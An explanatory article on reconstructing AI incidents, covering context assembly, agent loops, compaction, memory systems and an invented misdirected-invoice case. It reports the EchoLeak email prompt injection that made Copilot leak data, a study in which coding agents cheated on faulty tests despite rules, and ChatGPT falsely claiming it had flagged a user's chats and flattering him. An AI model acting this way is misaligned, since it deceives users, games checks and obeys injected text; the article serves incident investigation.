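# Reconstructing the conversation, memory and environment behind an AI failure

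## What has to be reconstructed when an AI system causes harm?

Reconstructing an AI failure means using surviving records to work out what information an AI system received before it did something harmful, what it did, and why. The practice is new and draws on digital forensics, which recovers evidence from computers, and on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It applies to incidents, meaning events in which the use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm.

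*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are properties of the product, such as its training data or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages). Contextual factors are specific to the interaction, and include the task, the tools, and the documents and web pages the system received. Cognitive errors are lapses visible in the output, such as overlooking a line in a document, and usually result from system and contextual factors.

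Two incidents from 2025 show why an investigator cannot rely on examining the model alone. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt. The same year, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant disclose confidential data. In both cases, the problem came from text that reached the model from outside. A tester who later put a new question to the same model without that text would probably have seen nothing wrong.

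### What the model receives

A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can use only what that text contains and what it learned in training. The text is called the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as "the set of tokens included when sampling". It covers everything the model receives for one response: instructions, messages, stored information about the user, documents and the results of tools.

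Product software assembles the model's context afresh for each response, although a chat window makes the conversation look continuous. Developers who build on Anthropic's model Claude do part of this work themselves. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation history every time. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, and deletes it no more than an hour after its last use.) Developers may also write the earlier "assistant" messages in that history themselves, according to the same documentation. An investigator therefore can't treat a message labelled as the model's as proof that the model produced it.

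Much of the context never appears on the user's screen. Claude's apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic updates it from time to time. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the public can read one version of the prompt's core, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Tool descriptions take up more room. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison reports that he asked Claude's chat app to list its tools and got 23 names, including one for searching the user's past conversations.

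Investigators also need to reconstruct the system's memory, which is information about a user or task that the software stores outside the current conversation and adds to later contexts. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the product automatically selects what is relevant to a given response.

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, put the whole arrangement into a formula, in which an assembly function builds the context from its components and the model then produces an output with some probability. With a time index added, which reconstruction needs, it reads:

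c_t = A(system prompt, conversation, memory M_t, documents, tool results from the world W_t)

y drawn from p(y | c_t, model version, sampling settings)

The index t marks one call to the model, and c_t is the complete context for that call. A is the assembly function, ordinary software that fetches, selects, trims and orders the pieces of the context. M_t is the memory store at that moment. W_t is the state of everything outside the model that tools can reach, such as files, web pages, mailboxes and bank accounts, though only what a tool returned enters the context. The output y may be an answer to the user or a request to use a tool. The term p(y | …) is the probability of each possible output, given the context, the model version and the sampling settings (such as "temperature") that control how much chance affects the choice.

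The software literally draws each token at random, weighted by probabilities that depend on the context and all the tokens already picked. A different word early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

Two apparently identical requests can produce different results for several reasons, which the formula helps to distinguish. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) reports three from an examination of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine: chance in sampling (the draw of y), variation in how the software assembles the context (A, working on a changing M_t), and outside services that return different responses at different times (W_t). The same request for a reminder sometimes led the assistant to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a file of periodic tasks, so an examiner who knew only one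 of those patterns could look in the wrong place.

### The agent loop

An agent is an AI system that acts in steps by calling tools and reading their results. It runs through the formula many times in the course of one task. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming work:

1. The software assembles the context and calls the model.
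2. The model's output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call: a structured request such as "run this command" or "read this file".
3. The software, not the model, carries out the tool call and appends the result to the context.
4. The software calls the model again with the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the output contains no further tool call.

A turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each call may change the environment that the next one reads, and a misleading result from the third step is still in the context at the thirtieth.

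The user's message can be a very small part of the context. In Bolin's example, the user types one sentence asking for a diagram. Before that sentence, the context already holds a system message, the tool definitions, the model's instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, and a note on the current folder. OpenAI's server supplies the system message and the program on the user's computer supplies the rest, so a log from that computer would lack the system message. The model's reasoning from earlier steps would also be unreadable in that log, because it passes between the server and the computer in encrypted form, with at most a summary in plain text.

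As long as Codex only appends to the context, each context begins with the whole previous one, so an investigator can recover the earlier inputs from a single complete request late in the run. This stops working at compaction, when the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits.

### An invented case: the misdirected invoice

The following case is invented. It involves no real company or product, and it will serve as the running example from here on.

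A small firm uses an agent to handle its bills. The agent can read the firm's mailbox, browse the web and make payments. In September a supplier emails an invoice, and the bookkeeper writes to the agent: "Please pay this one." The agent replies that it has paid. Three weeks later the supplier sends a reminder. The money went to a different account from the one on the invoice, and nobody at the firm can say where the agent got that account number.

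Three things may have led the agent to pay the wrong account. In March the bookkeeper, worried about forged invoices, had asked the agent to take known suppliers' bank details from their websites, and the agent saved this as a preference in its memory. The payment details page on the supplier's website now shows the correct account, but someone has edited it since September. And in August, in the same long conversation, the bookkeeper had mentioned that this supplier was changing banks and that the number on its next invoice would be the right one. The software has since compacted that conversation, and the summary contains nothing about banks. It is unclear whether the compaction came before the payment. If it did, the August remark may not have been in the context when the agent paid.

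In the formula, the preference belongs to M_t, the web page to W_t, and the lost remark to the conversation as A passed it on. Each of the three is, or may be, different now from what it was in September.

### Four goals, each harder than the last

An investigator of this case might want to find out what was said, rebuild the exact context, rerun the system, or show what caused the outcome. People often call all four "reconstruction", but they require different evidence.

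Reconstructing what was said requires the messages and, for an agent, the tool calls and their results. A trace records all of these with their times. After an incident, people tend to circulate only a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. A screenshot shows only what fitted on the screen, and its maker may have cropped or altered it. A shared link is better evidence of the wording, but it also leaves things out. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account holds the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and it may cover only one response. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that people who open the link do not see the user's custom instructions, which apply to every chat. Shared links for Claude leave out the files that the user attached, as Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*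 notes. If the answer relied on a sentence in an attached PDF, the shared chat would show the answer without its source.

In the invoice case, a screenshot would show a request to pay and a reply that the agent had paid, but not the visit to the supplier's page or the account number. What the user could see is still worth establishing, because the bookkeeper could hardly have objected to a step that never appeared on her screen. Gruber and Hilgert advise examiners to distinguish what the user saw from what the system recorded, because OpenClaw's transcript on disk includes tool calls and intermediate reasoning, while the user may have seen only the final text.

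A full transcript is not enough to rebuild the exact context. OpenClaw does not permanently store the context it assembles for each call. It sometimes keeps a list of the files that went into the prompt, but the list may be missing or describe only the latest state. Gruber and Hilgert suggest reconstructing part of a memory file's history from the transcript, which preserves the contents wherever the agent read or wrote the file with its own tools. This method misses changes the user made by hand in a text editor. Even if the bookkeeper's preference is still in the store, unchanged since March, that does not prove the software put it into the context for the September payment. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that unless a system records which stored items it used at the time of an action, a later auditor can only guess from the current contents.

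Rerunning the system requires the context and the other terms of the formula. Ezell and colleagues list the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, the temperature and the random seeds. For serious incidents, they would also give investigators access to the software and the model itself. Rerunning an agent also requires a stand-in for its environment, because the run continues past the first output. When the model requests the supplier's page, the stand-in has to return the September version, and when the model requests a payment, it has to respond without moving any money.

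Even then, the rerun may differ from the original run. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control, and OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. The ordinary software's output, such as configuration files and folder layouts, stayed the same, but the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the notes it wrote to memory varied. A single rerun in which the agent pays the right account would therefore prove little about what happened in September, while one in which it pays the wrong account would show that those inputs can produce the error, though not how often.

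The last goal, showing what caused the outcome, is a different kind of task from the others. Gruber and Hilgert separate recovering facts from attributing causes. They call attribution interpretive because it involves reasoning about how existing pieces of evidence relate, not finding new ones, and they add that even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. In the invoice example, suppose that the March preference sent the agent to the website, and that the website showed a wrong number. The agent might have used the invoice if the preference had not been stored, and the preference would have done no harm if the page had been correct. Since removing either one could have prevented the loss, it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

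The model's own reasoning text sometimes helps an investigation, but it may be only a summary, or absent. In Anthropic's interface, the field for it stays empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Gruber and Hilgert point to research in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. A sentence such as "the user prefers website details" would be a good lead, but an investigator would still want to test it, for instance by rerunning the payment without the preference.

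The order of difficulty is not quite strict, because a good trace can answer part of the causal question without a rerun. If the September trace contains the text that the supplier's page returned, including the wrong account number, and no earlier input contains that number, the investigator knows where the number came from. The investigator would still not know why the payment used the number from the page instead of the one on the invoice.

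## How can a long conversation change a single answer?

In the invoice case, the agent may have preferred the number on the web page because of messages from weeks earlier in the conversation. As long as those messages are still in the context, they can affect the next answer as much as the newest message does. An answer that makes no sense given only the last question may be predictable from the two hundred messages before it.

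Earlier turns can change a later answer because the model tends to continue in the manner of its own past statements, including its mistakes. Instructions from the start of the conversation also lose influence as more text follows them. In a very long conversation, truncation or compaction removes the oldest text from the context.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Part of the decline in success over a long task comes from having more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. At 99% per step, that chance drops below one half at the 69th step, even though the model is no worse at step 69 than at step 1.

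Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models also get worse as a task goes on. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant 99% accuracy per step would have left about 86% of runs without a mistake.

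A model's accuracy might fall during a long conversation because the context grows, or because the model's own errors make further errors more likely. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is fully correct and accuracy is still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, the drop is due to length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors, because the length stays the same.

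Both the length of the conversation and the errors in it reduced accuracy. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone had little effect on them. But they still got worse as the injected errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards likely continuations, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

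Versions of the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Many current models also reason before answering, so this particular failure is probably rarer now. But a model can recompute a running total from the words alone and ignore its earlier answers, whereas an agent halfway through a month of invoices often has to rely on its earlier work.

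How often a model corrects an error also depends on whose statement the error appears to be. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and moved them, word for word, into messages that seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who pastes an old transcript into a new chat as one long user message therefore changes the experiment, because the model no longer receives its old statements as its own.

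### What the history contains

Mistakes carried forward in the running-total experiment, and other kinds of content do too. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The games ran for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but 20.6% of the time with 80.

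To find out whether length was responsible, Liu and colleagues kept all 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. They did this in another of the games, the Trust Game, with five models. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five, and for one of them it went from 6.9% to 97.4%, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's account. The prompt was as long as before, so the content of the history had done most of the damage. (The invented rounds were uniformly friendly, which leaves open whether the models responded to the missing betrayals or to the added goodwill.)

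Written reasoning did not help here and often made things worse. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 past rounds of its most difficult game, it cooperated every time if it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time if it reasoned first. A difference between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the Qwen3 result. Old wrong sums don't help in finding the next total, but a partner's past betrayals are relevant evidence, and the reasoning often listed them at length.

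These were artificial games with fairly old models. More recent experiments come closer to an agent at work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test and told the agents to report a task they could not complete. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose weights stayed the same throughout, as did the rule in its instructions.

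A single sentence could change how often agents copied or cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another condition, lone agents saw no cheat, only a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. An investigator could easily overlook such a sentence as routine.

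Vaid then gave agents a second, unrelated problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. Someone who read only the part about the second problem would see an agent break an explicit rule for no visible reason. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%), so most of the influence apparently came from the full text of the conversation.

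Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Investigators who rerun an incident on a different model could therefore wrongly conclude that the conversation history did not cause the failure. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages do not measure rates in ordinary use.

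### Safeguards in long conversations

A model also learns safety behavior in training and has to apply it to whatever context it receives. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened or how long conversations were when it began.

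OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related weakness in the company's agents, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training for this ability produced a model that followed its instructions for longer.

People usually check a complaint about a chatbot by opening a new chat and asking the same question. By OpenAI's account, the safeguards work best in a new chat, so a good answer there is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved at message 900 of an old one.

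OpenAI has since updated GPT-5 and put the updated model's reliability at over 95% even in longer and more difficult conversations, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training on warning signs that emerge gradually. In the company's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is hard to say how often the safeguards still fail.

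The same update introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some presumably contain errors. They may well be an improvement for users at risk, but they are also another input that investigators cannot see in the conversation, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

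### What two full transcripts contained

Controlled experiments show what can happen, but they use short, artificial histories. Evidence from real long conversations comes mostly from individual cases. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes how psychiatrists have begun turning to patients' chat logs for more evidence. Two cases from 2025 show why the whole log matters.

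Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He spent about three weeks in a state of paranoia (Fortune, October 2025). The conversations ran to a million words over 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune's Chinese edition.

Any page of that log would have shown a chatbot flattering a user, but the full log also showed that Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real. ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was, according to a summary of the case by a psychiatrist and his co-authors (Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues). A reader who saw only the last days might conclude that Brooks had never doubted it.

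Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. Readers can't recognize these assurances as false from the transcript alone, because they also need to know what ChatGPT can do. Reading such a long log also carries risks. Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he went through it, as Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

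Brooks eventually broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not spent three weeks agreeing with him, but it was also a different model, so we can't tell from this episode which difference mattered. The log alone also can't establish that the early reassurances caused the later ones, because a model inclined to flatter might have given the same answer fifty times without any history.

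The other case is in litigation. The lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The details that follow are the parties' claims, not a court's findings.

The complaint relies partly on counts from the full record. Tech Policy Press reports that it alleges Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's automatic moderation flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the allegations summarized by Fortune (2025) in August, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

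In its court response that November, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. The company argues that a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

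The two sets of numbers are compatible. A log this long can contain a hundred referrals to help and also many replies without one, and an excerpt could show either pattern alone. The count of 1,275 mentions includes messages that urged him to call a crisis line, so it is not a count of harmful replies. The totals also don't show whether the hundred referrals were spread evenly or became rarer as the conversations went on, which matters a great deal given what OpenAI wrote about long interactions. Finding out requires the messages in order, with their dates. The moderation scores are another reason to get the company's own records, because a screenshot or shared link of the conversation would not include them.

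### When the model no longer sees the transcript

So far the full log has been the best evidence available. Compaction complicates this, because a complete log can contain text that the model no longer received. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, make the distinction explicit. They write h_t for the complete history before step t and z_t for the context the agent actually gets. After each step the software adds the latest action a_t and its result o_t, and checks the length against a budget B:

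z_{t+1} = z_t + (a_t, o_t), if this fits within B

z_{t+1} = C(z_t + (a_t, o_t)), if it does not

C is the compressor, usually a language model instructed to write a summary. Its input is z_t, not h_t, so the second compaction summarizes text that already contains the first summary. A detail the first summary left out cannot return unless the agent looks it up again or someone repeats it. Meanwhile, the saved transcript, h_t, may keep growing with nothing removed.

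Min and colleagues measured the consequences in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through software commands. At 590 points where compaction occurred, they recreated the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either with the recent messages in full or with the new summary in their place. Over 4,640 such continuations, the summary led to more blocked or failed actions from the very first step, by about 11 per 100 continuations. From the second step, agents also repeated more of what they had already done. (The team rebuilt each state by running the recorded actions again and did not measure whether the result matched the original, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out.)

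Another test measured how well a summary preserves the effect of recent messages on an agent's next action. The researchers sampled 24 possible next actions in each condition and measured their distance from those of an agent with the full history, where 0 means identical behavior. The distance was 0.149 when the recent messages were kept in full, 0.233 when they were included only in the summary, and 0.289 when they were left out. The summary thus preserved some, but less than half, of the recent messages' influence.

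Agents also had trouble recognizing that they were done. At the point where a run had originally ended, agents with a very small budget stopped in 44.6% of samples when working from a summary and in 66.6% when they had the full history. An extra action usually does little harm in a simulated app, but in a payment system it could be a second payment.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that compactions usually add only a mild burden and that severe damage is concentrated at a few points. It also found that smaller context windows reduced how reliably agents solved tasks more than they reduced the set of tasks agents could solve at all. Knowing that a conversation was compacted explains little about a failure, so an investigator needs to find out what a particular summary left out.

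The instructions for compacting a conversation also affect how many tasks an agent completes. Kimi-K2.7-Code completed 82.7% of AppWorld tasks without compaction. On the same tasks, it completed 46.1% with the compaction prompt from OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, and 84.5% with a prompt that Min and colleagues had optimized. A rerun with a newer compaction prompt could therefore succeed where the original run failed, and the investigator might wrongly attribute the original failure to bad luck.

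A software bug can also remove text from the context. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described one such bug in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On March 26 the company had shipped a change meant to save computation. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of the bug, it kept clearing that reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

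The fault affected only sessions that had passed the idle threshold, so a tester who started a new session would not have seen it. Code reviews and automated tests missed it, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, even with full access to its own systems. An outside investigator would have needed to know that the user had taken a long break, which is visible from the message timestamps but not from the wording.

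The invoice case has the same difficulty, but it is harder to see. Min and colleagues counted blocked and repeated actions, and they acknowledge that this may miss silent errors. The misdirected payment was a silent error because it went through without an error message. The agents in AppWorld could also query the apps again for what the summary had dropped, but the bookkeeper's August remark about the supplier's new bank existed only in the conversation. Unless the invoice agent could search old messages, it had no way to recover that remark.

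The firm's copy of the conversation still contains that remark, so a reader would assume that the agent had the information and ignored it. To check, the investigator needs the time of the compaction and the text of the summary. If no log of compactions survives, the size of each request to the model may help, since the input usually shrinks sharply when a summary replaces older messages. A sharp drop before the September payment would suggest that the agent no longer had the remark when it paid. A drop only after the payment would suggest that it still did.

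## How do memory and personalization shape an answer, and how do they change afterwards?

If the agent had saved the August remark about the supplier's new bank to memory, the software could have put it back into the context for the September payment, even after compaction had removed it from the conversation. As far as anyone at the firm knows, though, the agent saved only the March preference.

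Memory is hard to reconstruct because it changes after the answer, and because the software may use only part of it for any one answer. With M_t again for the memory store, write q_t for the user's request and R_t for the items the software selects:

R_t = select(M_t, q_t)

Only R_t enters the context. An investigator who opens the settings page weeks later sees a newer version of the store, often shortened, and has to reconstruct R_t from it.

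### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the model added an entry during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The entry then stayed unchanged, even after the trip, which annoyed users but helps investigators. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that saved memories remain until the user deletes them, so an entry from before an incident is probably still there, and on some plans a version history shows earlier wording.

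In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT also draw on past chats, including details the user never asked it to save. For about a year, a background process that the company calls "dreaming" supplemented the saved list with memories curated from the chat history. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new version, starting with paying users in the US. It combines information from many conversations into one memory and keeps rewriting it. Users can read the highlights on a memory summary page.

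In OpenAI's example of the Singapore trip, the memory first reads "You're going to Singapore in July", and dreaming changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In the company's example without this change, a user who is back home asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends 24-hour restaurants in Singapore.

Suppose ChatGPT gave this traveler harmful advice in June about which medicines to pack, and an investigator opens the account in August. The memory would now describe a past trip. Unless the product had kept the earlier version, the investigator couldn't see how the memory described the trip in June or when the wording changed. The investigator could guess the old wording in this case, because the memory was rewritten to reflect that the trip was over. With most rewrites, the old wording is harder to infer. If dreaming merges several remarks about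 a user's health into one sentence, the investigator can't tell from that sentence which remarks came before the incident. Asking the June question again in August wouldn't help much, because ChatGPT would now be answering someone who had already returned.

An investigator also needs to know whether the account used the new memory or the old saved list on the day of the failure. Some users can switch between them, so the current setting doesn't establish this.

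### Claude and Gemini

Claude's older memory condensed a user's chats into one summary and updated it every 24 hours. The newer one saves separate topics while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes each topic as a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. A remark from the morning can now reach the user's next conversation, whereas under the older system it might not have reached a different chat that afternoon unless the user had told Claude to update its memory.

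The older system removed a deleted chat's contents from the summary, but the newer one keeps the memory entries from that chat, so an investigator may find a memory without the conversation that explains it. When Anthropic moved users to the new system, it let them export their old memory until September 9, 2026. If a user missed that date, the text behind an answer from last spring may no longer be available.

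Claude's chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, now share one memory, but only when Cowork runs in the cloud. A preference that a user mentions in passing in a chat can therefore affect a Cowork task weeks later if the task runs in the cloud, but not if it runs on the user's own computer. In company accounts, Anthropic doesn't log the changes that individual members make to their memories, so an employee who corrects an entry after an incident may leave no record of the original entry.

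Google's Gemini uses past chats by default, according to Google's announcement extending the feature to Canada, along with information that users have asked it to save. Subscribers in the US can also connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search history. Google warns that if a user deletes or updates an email or a photo, the change may not affect Gemini until days later. Even a complete copy of the mailbox from the day of an incident therefore would not establish what data Gemini could use.

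In November 2026 Google began rolling out a memory summary for Gemini that includes a history of changes, the feature an investigator would most want. It is officially for adult subscribers in the US, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports finding it on a free account outside the US, in the browser but not the mobile app. It is therefore worth checking both.

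### What users can and cannot see

When ChatGPT personalizes a response, it may show a list called Sources below the response, containing stored items that contributed to it. The list is a useful starting point, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says it may not show every factor that shaped the response, and shared links don't include it. The memory summary may also omit details that are less relevant, that OpenAI considers unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources the product doesn't display individually. A user can select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original.

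An item missing from both displays may still have been in the context. Gemini's display can also wrongly indicate that a response used saved information. Responses that did use it usually carry the label "Your saved info", but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label sometimes appears by mistake.

An answer may depend on more than the visible conversation even when memory is off. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may still use limited safety-related context, such as the "safety summaries" described in the previous section. OpenAI treats this as separate from the personalization settings, and it applies even to temporary chats, which can otherwise run without any stored information.

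Memory can also affect an answer without appearing in it. ChatGPT may use what it has stored about a user, such as a location or a diet, to write a web search query. The query determines which pages come back, and the answer may draw on those pages without containing any personal detail. The text of the query is the best evidence of this effect, if a trace preserved it.

### How much memory changes answers

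In May 2025, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The statement came in a longer follow-up to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which recounts how the company released an update to its GPT-4o model in April that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI mainly blamed changes in training, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

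ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats in April 2025. If it became more flattering that month, the new model, the new memory or both may have been responsible, and a transcript alone can't show which. Withdrawing the update would not, by itself, have removed anything ChatGPT had stored in the meantime.

Later experiments found much stronger effects under test conditions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models lists of 4 to 16 stored statements about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the list included statements from an unrelated part of the user's life that a good answer would ignore. In another 200, the user's stored beliefs could sway an answer that should have been objective. Each model answered each of these questions three times, and failed the case if memory inappropriately influenced even one answer. The median model failed 53% of the cases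 with irrelevant memories and 97% of those with stored beliefs.

We can infer little about everyday use from these percentages, because the researchers built the cases with a search procedure that favored whatever most reliably caused failures, and one bad answer in three was enough to count as a failure. Their controls are better evidence that memory was the cause. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures with irrelevant memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level. Turning memory off also greatly reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it.

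The step that selects memories had a large effect of its own. In one test, the software passed on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut the average failure rate with irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, and the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%. But on 100 other questions that required memory, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%. A company that adjusts such a threshold after an incident can change its product's answers without changing the stored memories.

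Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found that memory systems often retrieve something even when nothing is relevant. They wrote 1,700 test questions based on long dialogues and compared six models with and without memory. Scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory, because the models brought up personal details needlessly, repeated themselves or deferred to the user. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory and 38 with a system called MemU. Measurements inside the models showed that they gave memory text, for its length, more than twice as much attention as the question. (Attention alone doesn't prove influence, so the comparison with no memory carries more weight.)

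Some of the questions in OP-Bench referred to things the user had never said. On a scale where 100 means the model always resists the false memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. Although it is an old, small model and current ones may do better, an investigator who asks a chatbot "You remembered that I wanted this, didn't you?" should not put much trust in a yes.

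### When the memory leaves out the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that a memory could have a far stronger effect on a model's answer than the conversation it came from. The study used generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant. A model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. For the questions that the model got right with no history, the study measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that the misconception favored.

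On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole conversation. It switched more often with the three memory systems: 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 switched in at most 3.7% of cases.

The main cause was what the systems extracted. On the moral questions, Mem0 kept an average of 47 tokens per conversation, recording the user's claims but largely leaving out the assistant's replies. The switch rate was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism, because the retraction was in the user's own words. Relabeling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would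 process them too, halved the rate from 41.0% to 20.3%. A prose summary that covered both speakers, at about the same length as the memories, lowered it to 12.8%.

The old transcript can therefore mislead a reader. It shows the assistant correcting the user, so the reader would expect later answers to reflect the correction, but the memory may contain only the mistake. Pasting the old conversation into a rerun would recreate the test in which GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time, while the user's original situation was closer to the test in which it switched 41.2% of the time.

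### When agents write their own notes

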